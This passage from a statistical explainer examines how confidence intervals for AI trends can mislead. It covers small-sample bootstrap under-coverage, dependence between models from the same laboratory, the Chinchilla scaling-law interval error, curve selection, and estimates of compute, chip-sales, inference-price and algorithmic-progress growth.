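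Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that a separate group of very large models split off in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI's window ended with two such systems, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, where they had the most leverage on the fitted slope. Training compute did not keep growing that fast. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant an increase of about 550-fold.

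### Why small samples give intervals that are too narrow

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) says that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples", meaning that it contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level implies.

Part of the reason is that a line is fitted to be close to its points, so the points lie closer to it than to the true line. Resampling reproduces this understated scatter, which multiplies the interval's width by √((n − 1)/n) for an average of n values and by √((n − 2)/n) for a trend line fitted to n points.

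The percentile method also treats the scatter as known exactly, although a handful of points gives only a rough estimate of it. The classical remedy is to use Student's t distribution, which has a larger multiplier than 1.645 when data are few. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a slope's error divided by its estimated standard error follows a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) starts from this result. Vernotte and Lantz advise using the t multipliers for samples of fewer than 20.

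The table shows the combined effect for a trend line in this ideal case, when an analyst keeps the release dates fixed and resamples the deviations from the line.

| Number of models | Correct multiplier for a 90% interval | How often a "90%" percentile interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.35 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 82% |
| 15 | 1.77 | 85% |
| 30 | 1.70 | 88% |
| 100 | 1.66 | 89% |

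The problem is serious with fewer than about 15 models and negligible with the 333. For the four invented models at the start, the multiplier of 1.645 gives an interval of 2.9× to 8.6×, while the correct multiplier of 2.92 gives 1.9× to 13.0×.

Hesterberg's example is a student's record of the minutes of commercials in ten half-hours of television. The average was 9.21 minutes, and the 95% percentile interval ran from 8.38 to 9.99. The ordinary t interval for the same ten numbers ran from 8.21 to 10.20, about a quarter wider.

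A simple repair is to use resampling only to estimate the standard error, then apply the t multiplier. Hesterberg also describes an "expanded" percentile interval, which cuts off less of each tail to make up for both effects. Neither repair works for the five GPT models. When whole records are redrawn from so few, lines fitted to resamples with only two distinct models widen the interval while the understated scatter narrows it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. It is safer to show the five data points than to report an interval.

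### Models that are not independent

Every calculation so far has treated each model as a separate piece of evidence. A more general formula, which *Trends in Northern Hemispheric Snow Presence* (2022) uses for yearly snow cover, shows what happens when they are not:

Var(b) = ΣₖΣₗ (tₖ − t̄)(tₗ − t̄) Cov(yₖ, yₗ) / [Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]²

Var(b) is the square of the standard error, and Cov(yₖ, yₗ) measures how strongly models k and l tend to miss the trend line in the same direction. If models are independent, only the terms that pair a model with itself remain, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The term for two related models is positive if both came out early or both came out late, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the simple formula gives, and negative if one came out early and the other late.

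The fitted growth rate depends partly on when each laboratory releases its models. Suppose one laboratory always trains with three times as much compute as its rivals. If it releases models throughout the period, it raises both ends of the line and hardly changes the slope. If it releases models only in the last few years, they raise the recent end and make the slope steeper. Ten such models are not ten independent pieces of evidence for faster growth, because they all reflect the same laboratory's higher use of compute.

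In the earlier example on errors in compute estimates, 40 evenly spaced models with exact compute figures gave an interval of 4.3× to 5.9×. If the models instead came in ten groups of four, each group from one laboratory at about the same time, and deviations within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be roughly 2.5 times as large, as if there were only 16 independent models. The correct interval would then be about 3.9× to 6.5×, but redrawing models one at a time would still give roughly the narrower interval.

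Trends fitted to record-setting models are even less reliable, because a model counts as a record only if it beats the previous one, so one exceptional training run determines which later models are included. Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022. When they removed two of DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number of records rose to nine, because later models no longer had to beat them. With the two programs included, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. They advise against fitting trends to records because outliers are likely to dominate the results.

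If each new record also starts from the last one, a jump above the trend carries over to later records, and the series behaves like a random walk around its average growth. Extra points within the same window then add almost no information about the slope, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length rather than to the length itself. Vernotte and Lantz describe a similar limit in a timing experiment, where averaging more measurements stopped improving the result after about 1,000.

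### Remedies for dependence

The most direct remedy is to resample whole groups. A cluster bootstrap draws laboratories at random and includes every model from each one drawn, which preserves whatever a laboratory's models have in common. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, explains that methods of this kind allow any pattern of dependence within a group, but the groups must be independent of one another and the analyst must know which group each observation belongs to.

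The method needs a fair number of groups. With three laboratories, there are only ten different combinations to draw, however many models each has released. A data set dominated by a few companies may therefore give an unreliable cluster interval even if it has hundreds of points. Statisticians are still working on corrections for such cases, for example in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026).

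Laboratories are not fully independent either. They buy the same generations of chips, read the same papers and respond to each other's releases, so they often have good years at the same time. A block bootstrap accounts for dependence over time by resampling whole periods. The analyst fits a line, orders the deviations from it by date, and cuts them into overlapping blocks of, say, six months. The analyst then builds each new data set by joining randomly chosen blocks and adding them back to the line. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for scientists who study ozone trends, recommends a version of this method for series in which neighboring values resemble each other.

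The blocks must be long enough to capture the dependence between observations but short enough that there are many of them. Fourteen years of data contain 28 separate six-month blocks, but 27 months contain only four or five, so a block bootstrap would be of little use for the short-window estimate.

A hierarchical model gives each laboratory its own starting level and growth rate, and treats these as variations around a common average. Estimates for laboratories with many AI models depend mostly on their own data, while estimates for those with few move closer to the average. The interval for the common growth rate accounts for differences between laboratories as well as the scatter of individual AI models.

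Epoch AI fitted separate growth rates to the top models of three companies: 5.3× a year for OpenAI, 4.9× for Google DeepMind and 7.1× for Meta. These fits suggest what a multilevel model would find. The rates differ no more than expected from their intervals, and their precision-weighted average is a little over 5×. But three companies are too few to measure how much growth rates really vary, so the multilevel model's result would depend heavily on the prior. Resampling can also have several levels, as in the hierarchical bootstrap that the evaluator METR uses for its time-horizon trend.

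Epoch AI resamples models individually in its breakdown of compute growth, as it did for the 333 models. This is probably adequate for a long series with many developers. Frontier models come from a few companies and, by definition, partly depend on one another, so their published intervals are more likely to be too narrow.

### An interval that was too narrow to be true

The Chinchilla scaling law, an influential result in AI research, had an interval that failed this kind of check. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training data. The law is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained to test their answer.

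One of their three methods fitted a curve to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The exponent a = β/(α + β) determines how fast model size should grow with compute. If a is 0.5, parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

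Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI judged that interval implausible in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data for 245 runs from a figure in the original paper by reading the position and color of each dot. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the curve to 4,000 resamples. Their standard error for *a* was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as the original.

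Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower needs about 2,500 times as many training runs. That would be 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, then explained the cause. The program that searched for the best-fitting curve was minimizing the average error over all runs when it should have used the sum. The average is a much smaller number, so the program's improvements soon looked negligible and it stopped early. This happened in every round of the bootstrap, so the fitted values hardly moved from where they started and were almost identical from round to round.

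The same fault had also shifted the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 0.513 for a, about three of their standard errors above the original interval. The original curve implied that a developer should use around 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, and their other two methods supported that choice. The refitted curve also gives about 20. It is much less precise for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, where anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the fit.

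Errors from reading data off a figure might have widened the new interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this with software that recovers plotted values from the drawing instructions in a PDF file. From 115 recovered runs, they got an estimate of 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the original width. They also reproduced the very narrow interval by starting the search in every round from the curve already fitted to the full data, instead of refitting each resample independently.

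The advice to grow models and data together still held after the correction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts in four ways. They found that the main results withstood sizable changes and were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors.

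## How the choice of models and curve changes the answer

A bootstrap interval treats the analyst's choices as fixed, including which models to include, which dates to cover and what shape of curve to fit. In its 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI tried more than one option for several of these choices, using the same database each time.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
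|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7× to 4.6×) |
| Frontier, running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9× to 5.7×) |
| Frontier, earlier definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× (3.4× to 4.0×) |
| Frontier, running top ten, two outliers removed | After about 2018 | 4.2× (3.6× to 4.9×) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4× to 12.2×) |
| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1× to 7.3×) |

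The intervals for the two frontier definitions do not overlap. Over five years, growth of 5.3× a year multiplies training compute by about 4,200, compared with about 700 for growth of 3.7× a year. Each interval applies only to its own definition, so someone who is unsure which definition to use is more uncertain about the growth rate than either interval shows.

### Which models count as the frontier

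Under the earlier definition, a model was frontier if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. If the logarithm of training compute follows a bell curve, this selects about 22% of models in any period. The running top ten instead selects models by their rank at release.

Part of the difference in growth probably comes from the rising number of models. As developers release more models, the top ten becomes harder to enter, so the group pulls away from the average even if every developer grows at the same rate. The effect would not have to be large, because the top ten outgrew notable models as a whole by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) over the 14 years, less than the typical scatter of notable models around their trend line.

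Epoch AI prefers the top ten because it is less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute, and because it better matches the staff's intuition about which models are at the frontier. They had also chosen the 0.76 threshold to match their intuition. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they had picked their 2022 group of "large-scale" models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and that other interpretations were possible.

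Epoch AI also varied the number of models in the running top group from 5 to 20. The growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× a year, so choosing ten has little effect on the result. But all sixteen versions define the frontier by rank, so the check does not test that choice, which accounts for the difference between 5.3× and 3.7×.

### Language models catching up

The fastest rate in the table, 9.5× a year for notable language models, combines growth from before and after they caught up with the largest AI systems. Language models started well below the largest systems of 2017 and reached the frontier around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. They had to grow faster than the largest systems to catch up, but not afterward.

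A single line fitted to the ten largest language models gives growth of 10.0× a year. When Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change once, the best estimate for the date of the change was June 2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), and growth after it was 5.0× a year. If releases were evenly spaced, the 10.0× average implies that growth before the change was about 27× a year.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. If compute had grown 9.5× a year from there, the largest model of December 2023 would have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, which Google released that month. Growth of 4× or 5× a year gives 4 × 10²⁵ or 8 × 10²⁵, much closer to the estimate.

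That comparison favors the lower rates, because Epoch AI fitted them to data that included Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI also fitted trends to only the models released before June 2020. In that data, training compute grew 3.2× a year (2.7× to 3.8×) for notable models and 6.9× a year (5.9× to 8.0×) for frontier models. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, training compute grew 4.3× a year, which is outside both intervals. Two models are weak evidence about a trend, but an analyst in 2020 would have done better to treat the whole range from 3× to 7× as plausible than to trust either interval.

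### Two Go programs

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs from 2017, used far more compute than any other model of their time. The single growth rate for 2010 to May 2024 is 5.3× a year with or without them, because they fall near the middle of the period, where a point has little effect on the slope.

The two programs matter much more when the curve can bend. The best-fitting bend comes at the start of 2018, just after both programs, so they raise the starting level of the later segment and make that segment flatter. The effect also depends on whether the later segment has to start where the earlier one ends.

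| Growth in frontier training compute after the break (90% interval) | Segments must join | A jump is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| With the two Go programs | 3.3× (2.8× to 4.1×) | 4.4× (3.7× to 5.3×) |
| Without them | 4.2× (3.6× to 4.9×) | 4.8× (3.8× to 6.0×) |

Epoch AI reports 4.2× without the outlier programs and 3.3× with them. The 3.3× figure comes from a curve with no jump. When the programs are included, a curve with a jump is the better choice by Epoch AI's own figures, and it gives 4.4×.

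The same outlier can raise or lower the estimated growth rate, depending on where it falls in the period studied. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's 2018 trend and helped to steepen it. Lyzhov (2021) started from AlphaGo Zero and compared it with GPT-3. According to Sevilla and colleagues, this gave a doubling time of more than two years.

Epoch AI excluded these programs partly for their size and partly because they are game-playing systems. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, so they are weak evidence of how developers scale language models. This is a better reason than a poor fit to the trend line, but it would also apply to AlphaZero, a similar system that Epoch AI does not list among its exclusions. When an exclusion changes the answer this much, readers need the results with and without it.

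### Comparing four curves

Epoch AI compared four shapes for the growth of training compute. With y as the logarithm of training compute, t as time and τ as the date of a break, they are:

- Simple exponential: y = a + bt
- Kinked exponential: y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ), so the slope changes by c at the break
- Discontinuous exponential: the kinked curve plus a jump of size d at the break
- Hyperbolic: y = a − k × log(t* − t), so growth keeps accelerating and the curve becomes infinite at the date t*

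A more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so a close fit is not enough to justify it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets the fit against the number of adjustable quantities, or parameters:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared deviations from the curve and p is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 to the score, so it improves the score only if it reduces the deviations enough to offset that. If the candidate curves were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 6 corresponds to odds of roughly 20 to 1 in favor of the curve with the lower score.

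Epoch AI also compared the curves by cross-validation and refitted them to 1,000 bootstrap samples to count how often each had a lower BIC than the simple exponential. The table leaves the two Go programs out of the frontier data.

| Data | Curve | BIC relative to simple | Samples that prefer it | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Simple | 0 | | 3.27 |
| | Kinked | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 |
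| | Discontinuous | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 |
| | Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 |
| Frontier models | Simple | 0 | | 0.53 |
| | Kinked | −20.9 | 100% | 0.51 |
| | Discontinuous | −19.2 | 100% | 0.54 |
| | Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0% | 0.76 |

For notable models, the simple exponential has the lowest BIC and the hyperbolic curve has the lowest cross-validation error, both by small margins. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better and that it could not rule out an acceleration.

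The bootstrap percentages make the alternatives look stronger than they are. The fit counts repeated models in a bootstrap sample as separate evidence, so accidental patterns look more convincing than in the original data. For the discontinuous curve, the BIC difference was +9.5 in the original data, but 90% of the differences in the bootstrap samples lay between −13.1 and +9.0. Lower values favor this more complicated curve, so the bootstrap samples systematically favored it more than the original data did.

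For frontier models, BIC strongly favors a slowdown, and the kinked curve gives growth of 4.2× a year after it. Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 were using much less compute than was available and could catch up quickly, but it is not confident in this explanation. Lohn (2023), using a different definition of the frontier, also found a slowdown after about 2017.

Cross-validation gives weaker support. Without the Go programs, the kink reduces the prediction error by only 4%, and the discontinuous curve predicts slightly worse than a straight line. Cross-validation with randomly chosen models is also a lenient test of a trend, because most of the omitted models have near neighbors in the remaining data. It measures how well a curve fills gaps rather than how well it predicts the future.

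The criteria conflict more clearly for Google DeepMind's largest models. A discontinuous curve has a BIC score 34 points better than the simple curve's, but its cross-validation error is higher, and Epoch AI kept the simple curve. That curve gives growth of 4.9× a year. Recent growth is lower with a kink, at 3.5× a year, and higher with a jump, at 5.2×.

### An upper bound of 107,494× a year

The kinked curve for notable models breaks in December 2018, after which growth is 5.6× a year. The 90% interval for that rate runs from 3.9× to 107,494×.

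The upper bound comes from samples in which the fitted break fell very late. Epoch AI allowed the break to fall anywhere that left at least ten models on each side. The interval for its date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and a break in October 2023 leaves only seven months of data after it. With the scatter of 1.81 OOM among notable models, the slope of a line fitted to ten models spread over seven months has a standard error of about 3.4 OOM a year. Growth of 107,494× a year is 5.0 OOM a year, so chance alone could easily produce a slope that steep.

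The interval combines samples that place a break around 2018, which give believable rates, and samples that fit a steep line to a few recent models. It is therefore not evidence that compute might be growing 100,000-fold a year. The discontinuous curve, which can also jump, has an upper bound of 162 million.

### Why a search finds false breaks

When a trend has no break, a standard significance test still finds one 5% of the time if the analyst chose the date in advance. An analyst who searches for the best date runs that test at every possible date and keeps the strongest result. Neighboring dates give nearly the same fit, so testing 300 dates is equivalent to far fewer than 300 independent tests. But even ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

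For notable models, Epoch AI's chi-squared test of the kinked curve against the simple one gives a p-value of 0.011, which would usually count as significant. BIC still favors the simple curve, partly because of how Epoch AI counted parameters. Its published figures are consistent only if the kinked curve has three more parameters than the simple one, but a change of slope and a break date add only two. The third parameter acts as a modest penalty for searching. Without it, the BIC difference would shrink from 6.2 to 0.4, which is practically a tie.

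False breaks in a trend are more common when models are not independent of each other. If one very large training run leads competitors to attempt similar ones, several models in a row will lie above the trend, and a search for breaks can wrongly identify the end of that streak as a change in growth. This is a particular concern for frontier models.

An analyst who searches a trend for a break in growth can use simulation to measure the risk of finding one by chance. The analyst generates many artificial data sets with constant growth and the same scatter and dependence as the real data, then runs the same search on each. If breaks as strong as the observed one rarely appear, constant growth is a poor explanation for it. The analyst can also reduce the risk by choosing the candidate date before looking at the curve, based on an outside event such as the introduction of a new kind of chip.

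The slowdown at the frontier is probably too strong for the search alone to explain, but that does not mean something happened in 2018. None of the four curves allows growth to slow gradually, and data from a gradual slowdown would also favor a kink over a straight line. The fit would then give a date for the kink even though growth never changed suddenly.

### A 2026 example: AI chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that growth had been 2.5× a year since 2024, which is below the earlier interval. They estimated growth of roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge in capacity after the release of ChatGPT.

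The sales table behind the January estimate already contained both growth rates. It measures sales in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Sales grew 5.9-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, then at 2.6× a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. A single trend line through the whole period averages the two rates.

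The published January figure of 3.3× a year may include the unfinished last quarter of 2025, for which most of the sales were still missing. A line through the 14 complete quarters from spring 2022 has a slope of about 3.9× a year, and adding the unfinished quarter lowers it to about 3.4×. A change in the table's coverage raises the figure. The table covers only Nvidia and Google before 2024, and the companies added in the first quarter of 2024 supplied about 25% of that quarter's computing power, so some of the growth since 2022 comes from counting more companies.

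Starting in 2024 avoids the change in coverage and describes current conditions better, but it shortens the window. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

### What "10× to 900×" means for inference prices

Epoch AI's analysis of inference prices, the prices developers charge for running a model, reports declines ranging from 9× a year in the slowest of 21 separate trends to 900× a year in the fastest. Readers may see its results cited as a 40× yearly fall with a "90% CI" of 10× to 900×, but the analysis contains no such confidence interval.

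Each trend follows the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI took the scores at which new models had set records on six benchmarks. For each score, it listed the models that reached or beat that score at a lower price than any earlier model, then fitted a log-linear trend to their prices per token. It kept trends with at least four data points. The median decline was 50× a year. The 40× figure is for one trend, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

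The range describes variation between tasks and performance levels, not uncertainty about the typical rate. If the 21 trends were independent, a 90% interval for their median would run from roughly 18× to 180×. The true uncertainty is larger because the same few cheap models appear in many of the trends.

A confidence interval for the 40× trend itself would also be wide because the trend rests on only six models. The usual calculation for a fitted slope gives a 90% interval of roughly 4× to 400×. The 900× trend, for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, rests on four models released between May and December 2024. Their prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, a factor of about 60 in seven months, which the fit converts into a yearly rate. The 90% interval for that rate would run from about 6× to more than 100,000×. Some of the variation between tasks is therefore probably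 noise from very short series.

The estimate also depends on the time window. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. Epoch AI later summarized the result more cautiously, as a drop of more than 10× in the price of equivalent performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

Other definitions give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5× and 3.23× a year for the cost of solving problems on two mathematics benchmarks. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by market tier and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (about 1.9× and 1.6× a year). Models within a tier keep improving, whereas Epoch AI measured the price of a fixed level of performance.

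### Model averaging and multiverse analysis

Model averaging combines the results of several curves instead of choosing one. A common method weights each curve in proportion to exp(−BIC/2), which assumes the curves were equally plausible before the data came in.

Two curves fit the ten largest language models almost equally well. The kinked curve has a BIC of 136.3 and gives growth of 5.0× a year after mid-2020, while the discontinuous curve has a BIC of 135.7 and gives 6.7× (3.5× to 9.3×). Based on these scores, the kinked curve gets 43% of the weight and the discontinuous curve 57%, with almost no weight left for the simple curve. The weighted average on a logarithmic scale is 5.9× a year. Its 90% interval includes both the uncertainty within each curve and the disagreement between them, and runs from about 3.5× to 9.9×, compared with 3.1× to 7.3× for the kinked curve alone.

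Weighting both curves by BIC accounts for uncertainty that choosing only the kinked curve would hide. But cross-validation slightly favors the kinked curve, so different weights would be just as defensible. BIC can compare curves only when they are fitted to the same data, so it can't provide a weight for including AlphaGo Zero or for defining the frontier by rank.

An analyst can cover those choices with a multiverse analysis, which means running every combination of the reasonable options for each decision and publishing all the results. The four estimates of recent frontier growth, with and without the Go programs and with and without a jump, make a small multiverse. They range from 3.3× to 4.8× a year, and their intervals together cover 2.8× to 6.0×. Comparing the results also shows which decisions matter. Allowing a jump changes the estimate more when the Go programs are included.

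Testing statistical specifications on held-out data can rule out weak ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared four specifications this way for METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But these tests cannot determine whether a reader should care about notable models or the ten largest, and rates that answer different questions should not be averaged together.

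The main objection to both methods is that someone still has to choose the set of specifications, and Epoch AI's results show how much that choice can matter. Its sixteen rank-based definitions of the frontier gave estimates between 5.15× and 5.44×, and its one earlier definition gave 3.7×. A chart of all seventeen estimates would make 3.7× look like an outlier, even though the other sixteen come from small variations on a single idea. Adding sixteen different thresholds for the earlier definition could produce a second cluster near 3.7×, and the median of all the estimates would then fall between the clusters, at a growth rate that neither definition supports.

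## Algorithmic progress, a trend in something never measured directly

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before to match a given model, algorithmic progress is 3× a year. Better training data counts too, since it reduces the compute needed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* covers the same gains under a broader name.

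Training compute can be estimated for each model, but an efficiency gain can only be estimated by comparing models, ideally after retraining outdated designs at many sizes. Hernandez and Brown (2020) came close to this for image classifiers by retraining published models, and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The pace of progress also depends on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that it might vary by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a difficult one. Old designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms save less.

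Developers have little reason to retrain old language models at today's scale. Researchers therefore infer algorithmic progress from a statistical model of how a language model's performance depends on its size, training data and date.

### Inferring efficiency from size, data and date

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers. The results show how well each model predicts the text in standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper articles. About 231 models had all the information the analysis needed. The equation extends the Chinchilla scaling law with a term for the date:

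L = (A/N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the size of the training data set, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference date. The new quantities p and q measure how fast each part of the loss shrinks per year when N and D are fixed. A year of progress lowers the second part as much as multiplying the data by e^(q/β) would. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the yearly gain in compute efficiency is e^(p/α + q/β).

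The published estimates are α = 0.068, β = 0.040, p = 0.004 and q = 0.036. These give an exponent of 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, or a gain of 2.6× a year. At that rate, the required compute halves every 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues chose this equation from about 90 specifications (15 equations, each with six settings of a penalty on large coefficients) by cross-validation, leaving out one model at a time. The preferred specification had a mean squared error of 0.0486, while the best one without any date effect had 0.0631. Later models therefore do better for their size. But the data give little indication of why, because equations in which all the progress comes from better use of data, or all of it from better use of parameters, predict almost as well as the preferred one.

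### Eight months, or somewhere between 5 and 14

The main estimate is that the required compute halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows this estimate to one decimal place, along with three of the checks.

| Analysis | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Progress per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
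| Correlated errors within a paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 2.8× (1.8× to 18×) |
| Ten best specifications combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× (1.6× to 260×) |
| Repeated training data counted each time | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 11× (1.5× to 380×) |

Models from the same paper tend to share code and test procedures, so the preferred analysis includes at most three per paper. The analysis in the second row includes them all, estimates the correlation between their errors (about 0.45) and resamples in clusters. Ho and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their main one. The two intervals look similar as halving times in months, but the upper end of the yearly rate nearly triples, because when progress is fast, a small difference in halving time means a large difference in yearly rate.

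The last row drops around 90 models for which nobody reported how many passes training made over the data. When Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass for those models, the halving time went back up to 9.1 months. All these intervals use about 100 bootstrap rounds, so two or three rounds determine each end.

An attempt to leave out transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. Read literally, the interval includes infinitely fast progress (a halving time of zero) but excludes the possibility of no progress (an infinite halving time). A yearly rate avoids this problem, and its interval would include 1×, which means no progress.

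### Why the data cannot separate compute from date

The largest models are usually also the newest. Ho and colleagues note that developers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to disentangle. Statisticians call this collinearity. Take four invented models:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22.0 | 20 |
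| 1 | 10^22.7 | 30 |
| 2 | 10^23.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 10^24.1 | 50 |

Compute grows 5× a year and the score rises 10 points a year. How much of the rise comes from algorithms depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, which these data cannot determine. Every row below fits all four models perfectly.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms | Algorithmic progress |
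|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2× a year |
| 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.5× a year |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 20× a year |

Halving the assumed value of compute raises estimated algorithmic progress from 2× to 20× a year. Algorithms then account for more of the rise in performance, and each point of that rise is equivalent to more compute. This is why intervals for algorithmic progress tend to extend so far upward.

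A model that departs from the pattern would help distinguish the three explanations. Suppose a model released in year 3 took only 10²² FLOP to train. The explanations predict scores of 29, 33 and 40. A score of 33 would favor the second, but if scores vary by 5 points for unrelated reasons, it would rule out only the third.

In a fit with both compute and date, collinearity multiplies the standard error of the compute effect by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute. For Epoch AI's notable models, date explains 60% of the variance in the logarithm of compute, so the factor is 1.6. Frontier models lie much closer to their trend line, and their scatter in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis implies a factor of roughly 4. Restricting the data to frontier models, which readers care about most, therefore makes it harder to separate the effect of compute from that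 of date.

Ho and colleagues found an extreme version of the problem when they tried an equation that used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. In that equation, compute had very little effect on the loss. Its exponent was 0.004, while their main results imply about 0.05, and the estimated halving time fell to between 1 and 5 months. They rejected the equation because it ignores the need to balance parameters with data and because it predicted held-out models very badly.

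### Laboratories that differ in skill

The 2024 equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can bias the result. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms need less data to compete, more data will appear to help less than it does, and the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to the date. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the bias goes the other way.

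Whitfill simulated this with the data set sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The size of the bias depends on Whitfill's assumption about how much laboratories differ.

There is some evidence that the 2024 study overestimated progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study estimated 0.04. If these figures are taken at face value, the study overstated the logarithmic rate of progress about ninefold, so 2.7× a year would become about 1.1×.

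Ho and colleagues had already offered another explanation for their low exponents. Most of their models were trained with between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and acknowledges that the studies could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

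### Two intervals around 3× a year

In early 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard put algorithmic progress at 3.0× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.8× to 4.4×. An edition of the dashboard copied on Longterm Wiki labeled its figure "Likely" and defined progress by prediction accuracy in pre-training, the same kind of performance the 2024 study used.

Anson Ho's February 2026 review also gives 3× a year for that study, but with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, recalculated after the data were updated. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is about eight times as wide as the dashboard's, and the change from 90% to 95% explains very little of the difference. The wider interval is much more believable because the data only weakly separate compute from date, though it still leaves out the bias Whitfill describes. The Epoch AI dashboard of November 5, 2026 no longer lists a figure for algorithmic progress.

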